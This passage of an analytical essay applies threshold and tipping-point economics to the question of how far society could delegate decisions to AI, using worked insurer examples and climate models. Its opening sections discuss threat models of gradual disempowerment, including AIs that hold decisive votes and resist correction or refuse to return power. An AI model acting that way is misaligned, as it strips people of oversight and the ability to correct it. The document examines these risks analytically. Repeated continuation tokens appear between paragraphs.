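In RAND's interview, Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not get control back. If AIs are in charge, they would have to decide to return power. People may no longer have the skills to take over. And once AI is part of many decision-making structures, removing it would be very costly and complex. Of these, only a refusal by the AIs would shut people out completely. A determined society could overcome lost skills and high costs in time, and individual skill seems to return with practice.

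The RAND model counts the decisions that AIs control, and EleutherAI's model, though built for AI development, suggests how willing AIs might be to give those decisions up. AIs that held every decisive vote but cooperated would return the votes when people asked. The danger is greatest when AIs hold the votes and resist correction. But even cooperative AIs would have to be asked, and people who see only the options an AI has chosen may never think to ask.

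Sienicki and Sienicki set a demanding test for permanent disempowerment. People must have lost both meaningful influence and, for good, every realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on AI, temporary delegation, or a limited period without control is not enough. Failing to recover by some date isn't proof either, because one has to explain why no realistic means of recovery remains. By this test, a software company that can't switch off its agents without stopping the business is not permanently disempowered, since it could hire engineers and rewrite its code over several years. But the test gives little weight to rights that exist only on paper, because it depends on whether people can reverse the delegation in practice.

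This test may be stricter than necessary for deciding how far to delegate. Suppose that crossing a threshold causes the same loss every year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, where a loss counts for about 5 percent less with each year it is delayed, a loss lasting thirty years has 77 percent of the present value of one that lasts forever, compared with 26 percent at a discount rate of 1 percent. Someone who discounts heavily can therefore treat a very long loss as nearly permanent, and the dispute over permanence matters most to people who care about the distant future almost as much as the present.

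Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out the people who would resist it. In the two accounts he examines, one of them by Kulveit and colleagues, he finds only feedback that makes matters worse. New technology has often provoked organised opposition, from the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, to the Writers Guild of America, which demanded rules on AI in 2023. The workers now at risk are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička also doubts that the loss of control would be the same everywhere, because the United States, the European Union and China govern AI differently. He expects many possible futures, including some in which the loss reverses. Fear of losing control could also redirect AI development before AI reaches any technical threshold, which he calls a "social singularity".

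Jedlička's historical cases give this only moderate support. He says himself that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He also lists lock-in, where early choices become hard to change, among the forces that send societies down different paths. One of his examples is Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a dispute over railway track width. But lock-in also makes it harder for a country to leave its path, which supports the case for permanence.

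Kulveit and colleagues anticipated much of the objection. They argue that people may not notice the loss, because the economy could thrive while their influence shrinks. Trying to protect people through one institution can make them more vulnerable to another. For example, a state that supports citizens who have lost their jobs to AI protects their income but gains power over them. Finally, revolt has worked as a last resort partly because soldiers and police can refuse orders. AI could replace many of them and help a government stop unrest before it spreads.

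If Jedlička is right and so are Kulveit and colleagues, there is probably a threshold past which protest can no longer reverse delegation. Protest can work while a state needs people to run and defend it, but enough delegation would end that need. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect people to act early, but those reasons don't show that acting late would work. He warns against assuming that societies will escape such traps because they have before, and accepts that people could still lose control permanently.

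Institutions learned to manage aviation, nuclear energy and medicine, which also gives some hope that they will learn to manage AI. Sienicki and Sienicki reply that this history shows improvement is possible, but not that it will come in time. The aviation industry could also learn from crashes because each one left the investigators and the rest of the industry intact, whereas a society that has lost the means to correct its institutions would not get a second attempt.

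### Whether anyone could know the level

With written rules, anyone can work out that the third AI seat is the one that matters, but informal influence is much harder to see. Suppose all five committee members are people, but some have stopped reading the papers and vote as an AI advises. If three do this, the AI has as much power as if it held three seats, although the table would still show ten human coalitions. Nobody, perhaps not even the members themselves, knows how many vote this way.

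Boudreaux suggests in RAND's interview that we watch how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide an AI's authority is. These trends are useful, but a falling override rate could mean either that people have stopped thinking or that the advice has improved.

EleutherAI's simulations also show that a low rate of observed misbehaviour can't prove that things are going well, although a high enough rate can show that they are going badly. Across all the sampled futures, 35 percent end well. The chance of a good outcome rises to 60 percent if observed misbehaviour is no higher than today when AI labour comes to equal human labour, and falls to 29 percent if it is higher. The same check gives 79 and 22 percent when AI labour is five times human labour. But every good path has a bad one on which observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points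 of the good path's level indefinitely.

The threshold is therefore unknown, and many institutions also don't know how much they have already delegated to AI. The economic models allow for an unknown threshold but assume that the decision-maker can see how much has built up so far. Someone managing delegation often can't, so they are in a worse position than the shelf owner, who can at least weigh her books.

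### Where the threshold model fits

Two tax offices could each let AI assess 95 percent of tax returns but differ in how easily they could return to human assessment. One keeps 200 human assessors, who check the remaining returns by hand and could train others, so it could return within a year or so, at a cost it can estimate. The other dismisses its assessors, closes its training scheme and lets its supplier redesign the records so that only the AI can use them. It might need a decade to return and struggle to find anyone to teach the work.

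The threshold model fits the second office much better than the first. In general, it works best for steps that destroy the means of reversing them, such as dismissing the last experts, scrapping the backup system, giving AIs a vote on their own removal, or replacing the officials and soldiers whose refusal could stop a government. It fits badly where people can easily switch back, as with translation or routine drafting in an organisation that still has people who can do the work. There, the only losses from a mistake are the harm done before people reverse it and the effort of reversing it, so trying the AI and watching the results is usually sensible.

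This distinction is independent of Amodei's distinction between automating tasks and handing over government. A ministry that asks AI for advice on every law, but keeps officials who can write laws without it, may take back control more easily than a hospital that has automated its record-keeping and got rid of any other way to keep records.

A society can also lose the means to reverse delegation before AI takes over the work. Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies and individuals have less reason to invest in skills that they expect AI to replace. A tax office could therefore close its training scheme and cross its threshold in a year when its delegation level didn't change. A rule based only on the delegation level would miss this.

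### If there are many small thresholds

Suppose one society has a single threshold, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and loses 1,000 if it crosses it. Another society has 100 offices, each with its own threshold drawn independently from the same range, and loses 10 for each one crossed. Before anyone has delegated anything, the expected loss from the step from 20 to 21 is the same in both societies: 1 percent of 1,000, or 10.

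If the first society reaches 20 without crossing its threshold, the hazard of the next step is 1 in 80, which raises the expected loss to 12.5. It also still has no experience of what a crossing looks like. When the second society reaches 20, about 20 of its offices have already crossed, and if the harm shows quickly, the others can learn from them. It can expect to lose about one more office with the next step. A planner can weigh that against the benefits like any other regular loss, with little extra caution for the unknown.

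Many small thresholds could behave like one large one for two reasons. Offices that all use the same few AI models and suppliers may cross their thresholds together, and they may need one another to recover. The first office to lose its assessors can borrow some from its neighbours, but the last one can't, so each crossing does more damage than the one before. The variety among countries that Jedlička expects would reduce both problems. A country that delegates slowly keeps people and institutions that others could later learn from, provided it can withstand being behind.

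## Calculating where to stop when a crossing would be noticed at once

The existence of a threshold is not enough reason to stop delegating, because stopping too early permanently gives up benefits to avoid a risk that may have been small. To calculate the stopping level, we assume for now that everyone would notice a crossing at once, so a system that still works has not yet crossed its threshold.

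### Comparing the gain with the risk

Suppose an insurer is handing its claims decisions to AI. The numbers here are illustrative and don't come from any of the economists' papers. Delegation runs from 0 to 100, and the insurer is now at 20. At delegation level Q, AI brings a benefit of 2Q − 0.01Q² million dollars a year, so the first units add the most and the last adds almost nothing. The insurer discounts the future at 5 percent a year, which makes a permanent benefit worth twenty times its yearly amount. Staying at 20 forever is worth $720 million. Full delegation forever would be worth $2,000 million if nothing went wrong.

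The threshold lies somewhere between 20 and 100, and the insurer thinks every level in that range is equally likely. Crossing it costs the insurer D million in present value and freezes delegation at the threshold level, so the insurer keeps the benefits it already had but can gain no more. Suppose D is 1,000.

At 20, one more unit of delegation raises the yearly benefit by about 1.6 million, which is worth 32 million if it lasts forever. The hazard is 1 in 80, so the unit's expected loss is 1,000/80, or 12.5 million, and the insurer should take the step. At 40, the gain has fallen to 24 million and the expected loss has risen to 16.7 million, so the insurer should continue. At 50, both are 20 million. Beyond 50, the expected loss exceeds the gain, so the insurer should stop there.

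For the general rule, let W(Q) be the present value of staying at level Q for ever, and W′(Q) the gain in that value from one more unit. Let h(Q) be the hazard and D(Q) the loss from crossing at level Q. A small step of size ε brings a gain of εW′(Q) if it is safe, and it has a chance εh(Q) of causing the loss D(Q). Strictly, the gain should count only if the step is safe, but that correction vanishes as the step gets smaller. So delegation should continue as long as

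W′(Q) > h(Q) × D(Q).

For the insurer, W′(Q) is 0.4(100 − Q) and h(Q) is 1/(100 − Q). The two sides are equal when 0.4(100 − Q)² = D, which gives a stopping level of

Q* = 100 − √(2.5D).

A loss of 250 million puts the stopping level at 75, and a loss of 1,000 million puts it at 50. If the loss is 2,560 million or more, the insurer should not go above 20. The total gain still available between Q and full delegation is 0.2(100 − Q)², half of 0.4(100 − Q)², so the insurer should stop once the loss exceeds twice the remaining gain. The factor of two is specific to the curves in this example.

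The loss need not be fixed, because only the loss at the current level matters for the next step. If the loss were 20 million for each unit of delegation at the time of the crossing, the stopping level would still be 50, where the loss would also be 1,000 million.

### How much risk the best plan accepts

If D is 1,000, an insurer that plans to go from 20 to 50 has a 37.5 percent chance of crossing the threshold on the way. If it reaches 50 safely, its position is worth 1,500 million. If it crosses, it is left with 140 million on average, far less than it would have had by staying at 20. The table compares this plan with others, assuming that the insurer moves quickly to its planned stop.

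| Planned stop | Chance of crossing on the way | Expected present value (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 720 |
| 40 | 25% | 963 |
| 50 | 37.5% | 990 |
| 60 | 50% | 967 |
| 70 | 62.5% | 903 |
| 100 | 100% | 573 |

A risk of more than one in three looks reckless for something irreversible. The rule allows it because the loss, though large, is only half of what full delegation would be worth. Few people would value a society's control over its institutions so little, and if that control is valued highly enough, the same rule forbids any further step. The rule also treats a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000 million as no worse than a certain loss of 10 million. An insurer that might not survive the larger loss should count it as more than 1,000 million.

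Nobody has measured the gain, the hazard or the loss for a real case of delegation. Stopping ten points too early or too late would reduce the plan's value here by less than 3 percent, but an insurer that ignored the threshold and went to 100 would do worse than one that never moved. The size of the loss is the hardest of the three to estimate. Raising it about tenfold, from 250 million to 2,560 million, lowers the stopping level from 75 to 20, so people who agree about everything else could still disagree about whether to go on.

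The chance that there is no threshold matters almost as much. If the insurer thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that a threshold exists, the hazard at level Q falls to 1/(180 − Q), and the stopping level rises from 50 to about 76. The chance of crossing hardly changes, at 35 percent, because the insurer goes much further. If the insurer thinks the chance is 10 percent, it should stop between 96 and 97. The loss needed to rule out any step from 20 also rises, from 2,560 million if the threshold is certain to exist to 5,120 million at 50 percent and 25,600 million at 10 percent. Someone who doubts that a threshold exists would therefore rule out any step only if they believed a crossing would cause a very large loss.

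### From a cake to an aquifer

Kemp and Long (2007), in *Extracting Several Resource Deposits of Unknown Size*, trace the problem to a 1976 paper by Kemp about someone eating a cake of unknown size. The cake stands for a mineral deposit. The eater wants it to last, but any bite may finish it, and Kemp wrote of "a moment of sorrow" when consumption drops to zero. If the cake's size is known, an eater who discounts the future should eat a little less each day. Kemp showed that this need not hold when the size is unknown.

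Kumar (2005), in *How to eat a cake of unknown size*, reworked the problem using the hazard, which here is the chance that the next bite finishes the cake. If the cake can't be larger than some maximum, the hazard should rise as the eater nears that maximum, and the best plan is to eat less and less. If the hazard is constant, the eater can't learn anything about how much is left from how much is gone, and so should keep to a steady rate.

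Every bite takes the cake eater further into the unknown, so the only way to stop taking risks is to go hungry. Tsur and Zemel (1994), in *Uncertainty and Irreversibility in Groundwater Resource Management*, avoided this problem by studying an aquifer that refills. Seawater may ruin the aquifer permanently if the water falls below some unknown level, but this can happen only when the water drops below its lowest level so far. Farmers who pump no faster than the aquifer refills can therefore continue forever without adding risk. Delegation is like the aquifer because the insurer keeps benefiting from the decisions it has already handed over, even if it hands over no more.

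A second paper, *Endangered Species and Natural Resource Exploitation* (Tsur and Zemel, 1994), starts from the dispute over the Tellico dam in Tennessee. In 1973, when the 100 million dollar dam was almost finished, a zoologist found a small, previously unknown fish, the snail darter, in the river the dam was about to flood. The Supreme Court ruled against the dam, but Congress later exempted it, and it was completed in 1979. In the paper's model, people divert water from a river, and a species dies out if the water falls below a critical level. Extinction brings a fixed penalty, after which people can use the water as they like.

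If people know the critical level, they compare the penalty for crossing it with what they would give up by never going below it. If the penalty is larger, they stop exactly at the critical level. Otherwise, they let the species die. Protecting a species that needs more water requires giving up more, so people have to value it more for it to survive. If people don't know the critical level, they may have good reason to stop at any of a range of levels.

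### Why it is often best to stay put

Liski and Salanié (2026) give a general version of this result in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*. The stopping level of delegation is lower than the level people would choose if there were no threshold. People who start below the stopping level should rise to it. Those who start above the no-threshold level should come down to it. Those who start between the two should stay where they are.

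For the insurer with a possible loss of 1,000 million, these levels are 100 and 50. Suppose another insurer with the same prospects has already reached 70 without a crossing. One more unit would earn it 12 million but add an expected loss of 33 million, so it should not go on. Going back one unit would cost it slightly more than 12 million and make it no safer, because it already knows that 70 is safe. The first insurer should therefore stop at 50 and the second should stay at 70, although they agree about the benefits, the risks and the loss. *Accounting for global warming risks* (Tsur and Zemel, 1996) derives the same kind of range for greenhouse gases.

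The second insurer took too large a gamble, even though it won and its position is now worth 1,820 million. A plan to go from 20 to 70 has an expected value of 903 million, compared with 990 million for stopping at 50. The second insurer's success would give the first a reason to follow only if the two had similar thresholds.

The result also separates whether to delegate more to AI from whether to undo earlier delegation, two questions that people often confuse. Someone can oppose the next step without wanting to reverse earlier ones. Likewise, nobody wanting to give up the AI systems they already use is no argument for adding more. Both points assume that any crossing would have been noticed by now. If past steps may already have caused one, going back might reduce the harm.

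All this also assumes that the hazard never falls as delegation rises. Suppose the insurer is at 30 and thinks there is an even chance of a threshold between 30 and 35, and otherwise none at all. The next unit brings a gain of 28 million and an expected loss of 100 million, so an insurer comparing one unit at a time would stop. Yet if it got past 35, it would know it could safely continue to 100. With those later benefits included, going from 30 to 100 has an expected gain of about 24 million, despite a 50 percent chance of crossing the threshold. An insurer with a single dangerous change ahead, such as dismissing its last human assessors, has to judge that change together with everything that would follow it. In their work on aquifers, Tsur and Zemel allow for several separate ranges in which it is best to stay put, and which one people end up in can depend on where they start.

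### Why smaller steps do not lower the total risk

Going from 20 to 50 carries a total risk of 37.5 percent whether the insurer does it in one step or in three steps of 10, although organisations often introduce AI gradually because it seems safer. The first step of 10 carries a 12.5 percent chance of crossing the threshold. If it is safe, the second carries 14.3 percent, and if that is safe too, the third carries 16.7 percent. The chance of getting through all three is 7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6, or 62.5 percent, which leaves a 37.5 percent chance of crossing.

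Diekert (2015) proves this in *Threatening Thresholds?* for people sharing a resource that collapses if they use too much of it. In one of his examples, whale-watching operators know that the whales tolerate the current number of tours, but more tours might drive the animals away for good. If more tours are worth the risk at all, the operators should add them in one go. Each increase shows them only whether the new number is safe, not how close they are to the limit, so adding the tours gradually would only delay the benefits. He also shows that the more use people already know to be safe, the less they should add. The same pattern holds for the insurer, which should add 30 points from a starting level of 20, but only 10 from a starting level of 40.

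Delay can cost little, though. If the insurer takes its first step now and the others after one and two years, its expected gain over staying at 20 falls from 270 million to about 263 million, so a fairly weak reason would be enough to justify going slowly.

Small steps would help if the insurer received a warning. Suppose that its staff visibly struggle to settle claims by hand whenever delegation is within 5 points of the threshold, and that they practise this after every step. With steps of 10, the insurer would see the sign before crossing in only about half of cases. With steps of 5, it would always see the sign first, so it could safely continue past 50 until the sign appeared. Diekert rules out such warnings by assumption. Brozović and Schlenker (2007), in *Resilience, Uncertainty, and the Role of Economics in Ecosystem Management*, draw on ecological research suggesting that monitoring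 an ecosystem in one state reveals little or nothing about how close it is to switching to another. Organisations may do better, because they can rehearse a return to human work, but someone has to show that a warning sign exists before they rely on it.

Small steps also help if going far past a threshold does more damage than going just past it. Diekert contrasts his result with a 1991 model by Rob, in which firms build factories without knowing how large the market is. Building far too much once costs more than building too little several times, so the firms do best to expand gradually. If the insurer can't halt in the middle of a step and every point past the threshold adds 20 million to its loss, crossing during a single step of 30 points means overshooting by 15 points on average, compared with 5 points for steps of 10. Allowing for the 37.5 percent chance of crossing, the smaller steps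 reduce the expected extra loss from 112.5 million to 37.5 million, which saves far more than the delay costs.

Whether gradual delegation is safer therefore depends on what the organisation can observe between steps and how quickly it can stop. If a hospital gives AI one new task every month but never checks whether its staff could take a task back, it gains little from going slowly except delay.

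### When knowing less means going further

Knowing less about a threshold seems like a reason to be more careful. The comparison here covers five beliefs about the threshold, all with an average of 60, and sets the insurer's loss at 1,000 million. Where a belief is a range, every level within it is equally likely.

| Where the threshold may lie | Gain from the first unit past the lowest possible threshold (millions) | Expected loss from that unit (millions) | Stopping level | Chance of crossing |
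|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 60 | 16 | 1,000 | 60 | 0% |
| 55 to 65 | 18 | 100 | 55 | 0% |
| 40 to 80 | 24 | 25 | 40 | 0% |
| 30 to 90 | 28 | 16.7 | about 45 | 25% |
| 20 to 100 | 32 | 12.5 | 50 | 37.5% |

At first, more uncertainty lowers the stopping level. When the range is narrow, the first unit inside it is so dangerous that the insurer should stop at the bottom of the range, and a wider range has a lower bottom. But a wider range also spreads the same total risk over more levels, so each unit carries less of it. Eventually the first unit is worth the risk, and the insurer should enter the range. In this example, that happens once the range is wider than about 39 to 81, and from then on more uncertainty raises the stopping level.

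The blog Pannell Discussions gives a related example, in which the best estimate of a threshold lies between 0.49 and 0.51. If people know the threshold is in that range, keeping a quantity at 0.49 instead of letting it reach 0.51 lowers the chance of a bad outcome by 100 percentage points. With the uncertainty assumed in the example, it lowers that chance by only 4 points, so there is much less reason to give up benefits to avoid that step.

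Brozović and Schlenker found a similar rise and fall in caution when they modelled an ecosystem such as a lake polluted by phosphorus, which releases extra phosphorus of its own above a threshold. A manager who is almost certain that the lake is well below the threshold has little reason to cut pollution, and some doubt provides a reason. If the threshold could be almost anywhere, however, a cut is expensive and hardly changes the chance of crossing. Their lake can recover, unlike the systems studied here, and they expect an even stronger incentive to avoid an irreversible threshold. The insurer's case shows that the same rise and fall can occur when a crossing is permanent.

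They contrast this with earlier work by Tsur and Zemel, in which more uncertainty about a threshold always made people more careful. The two results are compatible because more uncertainty meant a higher hazard in that work, whereas for the insurer a wider range means a lower hazard once delegation is inside it. Hoel similarly found, in *Resource extraction, uncertainty, and learning*, that the effect of more uncertainty on how fast people first use up a resource depends on what stays constant as the uncertainty grows. So anyone who says a threshold has become more uncertain also has to say how the probabilities have changed.

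In the published version of *Optimal management of an ecosystem with an unknown threshold*, Brozovic and Schlenker (2011) suggest that this may help explain why regulators give conflicting arguments about uncertain risks. The same could happen with AI. One official may know that a threshold is probably near 60 and become more careful on learning that it could be as low as 40. Another may have no idea where it is and see little reason to stop at any particular level. Both could be reasoning correctly from what they believe.

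The insurer is worse off knowing less about the threshold, even though it should then stop at a higher level. If research narrowed the threshold's possible range from 20–100 to 40–80, the insurer should stop at 40 instead of 50, but its expected value would rise from 990 million to 1,280 million. It would give up some delegation and avoid a 37.5 percent chance of crossing the threshold.

As with the bookshelf, the answer also depends on the loss. The widest range makes the insurer stop earlier than it would for a threshold known to be at 60, but only if the loss exceeds 640 million. It stops 10 points earlier if the loss is 1,000 million, but goes 15 points further if the loss is 250 million.

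Compared with having no threshold, an unknown one does not raise the insurer's stopping level, except in some cases where the loss shrinks as the stock grows. Tsur and Zemel, in *Pollution Control in an Uncertain Environment*, found that the threat of an irreversible event can lead to more pollution, whereas reversible events generally lead to less. Brozović and Schlenker attribute the difference to a more polluted environment having less value left to lose. An organisation that has already let most of its experts go might reason the same way about the few who remain, which is dangerous if those few could train others.

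### If the threshold moves

In these models, keeping delegation at the same level is safe only because the threshold doesn't move. Better AI may lower the threshold, as it lowers the boundary between keeping and losing a skill in Huang and Vishnoi's model. Suppose the insurer has reached 50 safely, so the threshold lies between 50 and 100, and this range then falls by one point a year. If the insurer stays at 50, the chance of a crossing is 2 percent in the first year and 20 percent within ten years.

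*Resource Exploitation, Biodiversity And Ecological Events* (Tsur and Zemel, 2004) makes a related distinction between ignorance and randomness. If the only uncertainty is that people don't know some fact about an ecosystem, there is a range of levels at which they should stay. If changing conditions can trigger the event at random, only isolated levels remain. A threshold that moves steadily isn't random, but it also removes the protection of staying at the current level.

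The insurer could avoid the risk by cutting delegation by one point a year, as fast as the threshold falls. After ten years it would be at 40 and earn 64 million a year instead of 75 million, and after fifty years it would have no delegation left. This policy is worth about 1,019 million in present value. Staying at 50 and accepting the growing risk is worth about 1,133 million, compared with 1,500 million if the threshold did not move. Staying is the better of these two policies only if a crossing costs less than about 1,310 million.

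## How much extra caution the climate models recommend

The insurer's numbers are invented, so we can't use them to work out how much caution a real threshold would justify. Climate economists have come closest to answering that, because they have working models of how emissions, warming and economic growth affect one another. They usually express caution as a tax on emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide. The best tax equals the social cost of carbon, which is the present value of the harm that one more tonne does. A possible threshold raises that harm, and we can measure the extra caution by the size of the rise or by how much lower the peak temperature ends up.

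### A threshold in a model of the world economy

Lemoine and Traeger added an unknown temperature threshold to DICE, a widely used model by the economist William Nordhaus. In DICE, carbon dioxide from production builds up in the air and warms the planet, and warming reduces output. Each year a policymaker divides output among consumption, investment and cutting emissions.

The climate models simulate two kinds of tipping point. In the feedback version, crossing the threshold makes the climate more sensitive, so a doubling of carbon dioxide eventually warms the planet by 4, 5 or 6 degrees Celsius instead of 3. In the carbon-sink version, the flow of carbon dioxide out of the air falls by 25, 50 or 75 percent. The policymaker knows what a crossing would do, but not the temperature at which it would happen.

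The loss from crossing is not a fixed penalty here, because it depends on how well people respond afterwards. Lemoine and Traeger therefore work backwards. They first find the best policy for a world that has already crossed, whose value is V₁. The value of the best policy before a crossing is then

V₀ = max { u + β × [(1 − p) × V₀(next year) + p × V₁(next year)] }

where u is the benefit from this year's consumption, β makes next year count slightly less than this one, and p is the chance of crossing during the year. The loss from crossing is V₀ − V₁.

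The prior is uniform between the highest temperature reached so far and an upper limit, Tmax. If the temperature rises this year,

p = (Tnext − Tnow) / (Tmax − Tnow),

and if it doesn't rise, p is zero. The main simulations set Tmax at 4.27 degrees above the level of 1900, which put the average threshold at 2.5 degrees as seen from 2005, when warming stood at about 0.7 degrees. A further 0.02 degrees in one year then carried a 0.6 percent chance of crossing. If the world reached 2.5 degrees without a crossing, the same 0.02 would carry 1.1 percent, just as each extra kilogram became riskier on the bookshelf. Without any threshold, the best policy lets warming peak at 3.33 degrees. The prior therefore gives about a 27 percent chance that no threshold matters.

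### Two reasons to hold back

If we leave out discounting and the lag between emissions and warming, the possible threshold adds this much to the cost of one more unit:

h × (V₀ − V₁) + p × (V₀′ − V₁′)

Here h is the hazard, and V₀′ and V₁′ are the changes in future value that the unit causes before and after a crossing. Lemoine and Traeger call the part with h the *marginal hazard effect*. It is the hazard times the loss, which the insurer compares with its gain. They call the part with p the *differential welfare impact*. It arises because a step taken today may turn out better or worse if the system crosses. The insurer's rule omits it because the chance of crossing during a very small step is close to zero.

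In a climate that has become more sensitive, each tonne already in the air does more harm, so the differential welfare impact generally adds to the tax. It can also justify less caution, as in Lemoine and Traeger's example of a heavily indebted government. More borrowing raises the risk that investors lose confidence, but if the government expects its neighbours to arrange a write-off in a crisis, as eurozone leaders did for Greece in 2011, it won't have to repay all of the extra debt. A tax office that expects to borrow human assessors from other offices has a similar reason to delegate too much.

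In the climate simulations, the differential welfare impact in any one year was negligible. Most of the tax increase came from the effect of today's emissions on the chance of crossing the threshold in later years. The current year's marginal hazard effect was the second-largest contributor.

### What the numbers came to

Without a tipping threshold, the best carbon tax for 2015 was near $10 a tonne. The strongest feedback version raised it to $13.50, and the strongest carbon-sink version raised it to $14. Peak warming fell from 3.3 degrees to between 2.8 and 3.0 in the feedback versions, and to between 3.0 and 3.2 in the carbon-sink versions. The carbon-sink threshold therefore justifies slightly more caution than the feedback threshold if we measure caution by the 2015 tax, but less if we measure it by peak warming.

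With these policies, the policymaker, like the insurer, still accepts a large risk of something irreversible. Under the model's prior, a path that peaks at 3.3 degrees has about a 73 percent chance of crossing the threshold, and one that peaks at 2.8 degrees has about a 58 percent chance.

Changing the prior changed the tax by more than a slightly stronger threshold would suggest. When Lemoine and Traeger lowered Tmax to 3 degrees, the 2015 tax rose as high as $16.50 and warming peaked just above 2.5 degrees. This is the most cautious policy they report, but the chance of crossing the threshold is still at least 78 percent because the threshold must now be close. When they raised Tmax towards 9 degrees, the policy approached the one with no threshold. At 9 degrees, even the no-threshold path has only about a 31 percent chance of crossing. Raising Tmax widens the prior but also raises its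 average, unlike in the insurer's table, where the average stayed at 60. Someone who is more uncertain because the threshold might be much lower than expected has no reason to be less cautious.

Lemoine and Traeger (2014) again put the fall in peak warming at up to 0.5 degrees in *Watch Your Step*, the journal article that followed the working paper. In the abstract, they give no percentage for the tax increase but stress that it grows over time.

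### Why the effect grows over the century

The growth comes partly from the hazard, which rises as the unexplored range shrinks, and partly from the loss, which also grows. If the climate becomes more sensitive while there is still little carbon dioxide in the air, sharp emissions cuts can limit the damage, but once there is a lot, the extra warming follows even after sharp cuts. The feedback threshold therefore has its greatest proportional effect on the tax shortly after 2100. A weakened carbon sink is harmful even if it comes early, because land and oceans can start releasing carbon whatever policymakers do. Its proportional effect peaks shortly after 2050.

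Wiskich (2024), in *Social Costs of Methane and Carbon Dioxide in a Tipping Climate*, gives another reason. If the temperature is going to keep rising, a little extra warming today only brings a possible crossing forward, because next year's warming would have passed the same level anyway. Extra warming at the peak, however, adds to the total chance of crossing. For the insurer, a loss of 1,000 million that happens one year early costs about 48 million, while a loss that would otherwise never have happened costs the full 1,000 million. Much of today's carbon dioxide will still be in the air at the peak, but the peak is so far away that discounting reduces the weight given to the added risk.

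Wiskich also describes an "inevitability" effect. If only one tipping event is possible, higher expected temperatures lower the social cost of emitting today, because the event would probably happen anyway. An organisation that has already decided on full delegation would likewise find little reason to hesitate at any single step, so it should question the whole plan before estimating the risk of each step.

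Researchers disagree about whether the extra carbon tax should start small and grow quickly. *Stochastic integrated assessment of climate tipping points calls for strict climate policy*, by Lontzek, Cai and colleagues, assumes that a tipping event can strike in any year, with a chance of 0.25 percent for each degree of warming since 2000. The risk therefore continues even if the temperature stops rising. In their main case, the event takes 50 years to reduce world output by 10 percent. This risk raises today's tax by about 50 percent, and the added part then grows by 0.81 percent a year, about half as fast as the ordinary tax. They compare the added part to an insurance premium, which people pay to reduce risk as well as the average loss.

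Gerlagh and Liski (2018), in *Carbon prices for the next hundred years*, explain when each pattern should appear. While warming is too slight to have triggered an event, people learn nothing from a year without one, and the carbon price should grow faster than the economy. Once an event could have happened, each year without one is good news, and the price should grow more slowly. With their estimates, these two effects roughly cancel out, so the price grows about as fast as the economy for a century. This result would change only if good news arrived far faster than they assume.

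### Disliking unknown odds

Nobody knows the probabilities for a climate threshold the way people know the odds of a dice game. Many people prefer known odds to unknown ones even when their best guess is the same for both, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion. How it affects the case for caution depends on how likely the bad outcome is.

Suppose a position is worth 100 million if a tipping threshold is not crossed and 25 million if it is. Someone who is neutral about ambiguity values each percentage point off the chance of crossing at 0.75 million. One way to represent ambiguity aversion is to average the square roots of the two values, 10 and 5, weighted by their probabilities, and then square the result. When a crossing is very unlikely, an ambiguity-averse person values a one-point cut at about 1 million, a third more than the neutral person does. When a crossing is almost certain,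 she values the same cut at about 0.5 million, a third less. The two agree when the chance is 50 percent. Above that, the ambiguity-averse person would rather keep her money for after the crossing, when she will probably need it, than spend it on slightly better odds.

The chance of crossing in any one year is small in the climate model, so ambiguity aversion strengthens the marginal hazard effect more than it weakens the differential welfare impact. When Lemoine and Traeger raised their measure of aversion from 2, which is neutral, to an extreme 100, the 2015 tax rose by 6 percent. By 2050 the increase was 12 percent for the middle feedback threshold and 7 percent for the middle carbon-sink threshold. Peak warming always changed by less than 0.2 degrees. Lemoine and Traeger (2016), in *Ambiguous tipping points*, again found only a small increase in the tax.

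This policymaker still uses a single prior and only dislikes the gamble more, so the result is little help in deciding what to do when experts propose quite different priors. Lowering Tmax from 4.27 to 3 degrees raised the highest tax by nearly a fifth, about three times as much as extreme ambiguity aversion did. For delegation, too, it would probably be more useful to debate where a threshold could lie than how ambiguity-averse to be.

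### Commitments and imperfect steering

The insurer can stop at exactly 50, but a climate policymaker can't stop the temperature so precisely, because warming lags behind emissions. The greenhouse gas already in the air can warm the world past a threshold even if its concentration stops rising.

Lemoine and Traeger compared their model with a version without the lag. In that version, the best policy holds the temperature at the highest level known to be safe for most of the next century, much as the insurer stays at 50. With the lag, the temperature peaks only once the concentration of carbon dioxide is already falling. Holding it at the peak would require higher emissions, which are usually not worth the damage they cause. The lag also makes the risk hard to see for anyone who looks at one year at a time, since a tonne emitted this year hardly affects this year's temperature.

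The same lag is useful when policymakers know where the limit is, because they can plan for warming to stop just below it. *Steering the Climate System* (Lemoine and Rudik, 2017) shows that the cheapest way to stay below a chosen level of warming is to use the climate's inertia to delay emissions cuts and allow more emissions in total. If the threshold is unknown, this delay could carry the world past it before anyone changed course.

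Delegation also has lags, such as contracts that run for years and training schemes that have stopped producing graduates. Suppose decisions the insurer has already made will add 6 points to its delegation level over the next three years. To stop at 50, it has to make its last such decision at 44. If it waits until it reaches 50, it will drift to 56, and the extra 6 points alone carry a 12 percent chance of crossing the threshold.

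In *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points*, Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues (2026) study a manager who draws on a reserve that also rises and falls by chance, and that tips if it drops to an unknown level. They prove that the manager needs to track both the current level and the lowest level so far because, as with Tsur and Zemel's aquifer, only a new low can tip the reserve.

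In some cases, the manager should let the reserve recover to a certain margin above its previous low before drawing on it. In others, she should first draw it down in one go and then keep a margin. In still others, no best policy exists. She would like to draw the reserve down at once to a chosen level without tipping it, but because she doesn't know where it would tip, she can only approach that result by drawing it down faster and faster.

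In the first of these situations, an insurer whose delegation level fluctuates should normally stay somewhat below the highest level it knows to be safe. If it is at 50 and an epidemic among its staff forces it up to 53 for a month, it has a 6 percent chance of crossing the threshold. If it starts at 47, the same epidemic takes it only to 50, which it already knows to be safe. The insurer gives up some benefit every year to keep this margin, so the margin's size should depend on how often such shocks happen and how large they are.

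### When one crossing can lead to another

When there are several thresholds, cutting emissions to avoid one also helps avoid the others, so their combined effect might be smaller than the sum of their separate effects. But crossing one threshold can make crossing the next more likely or more harmful.

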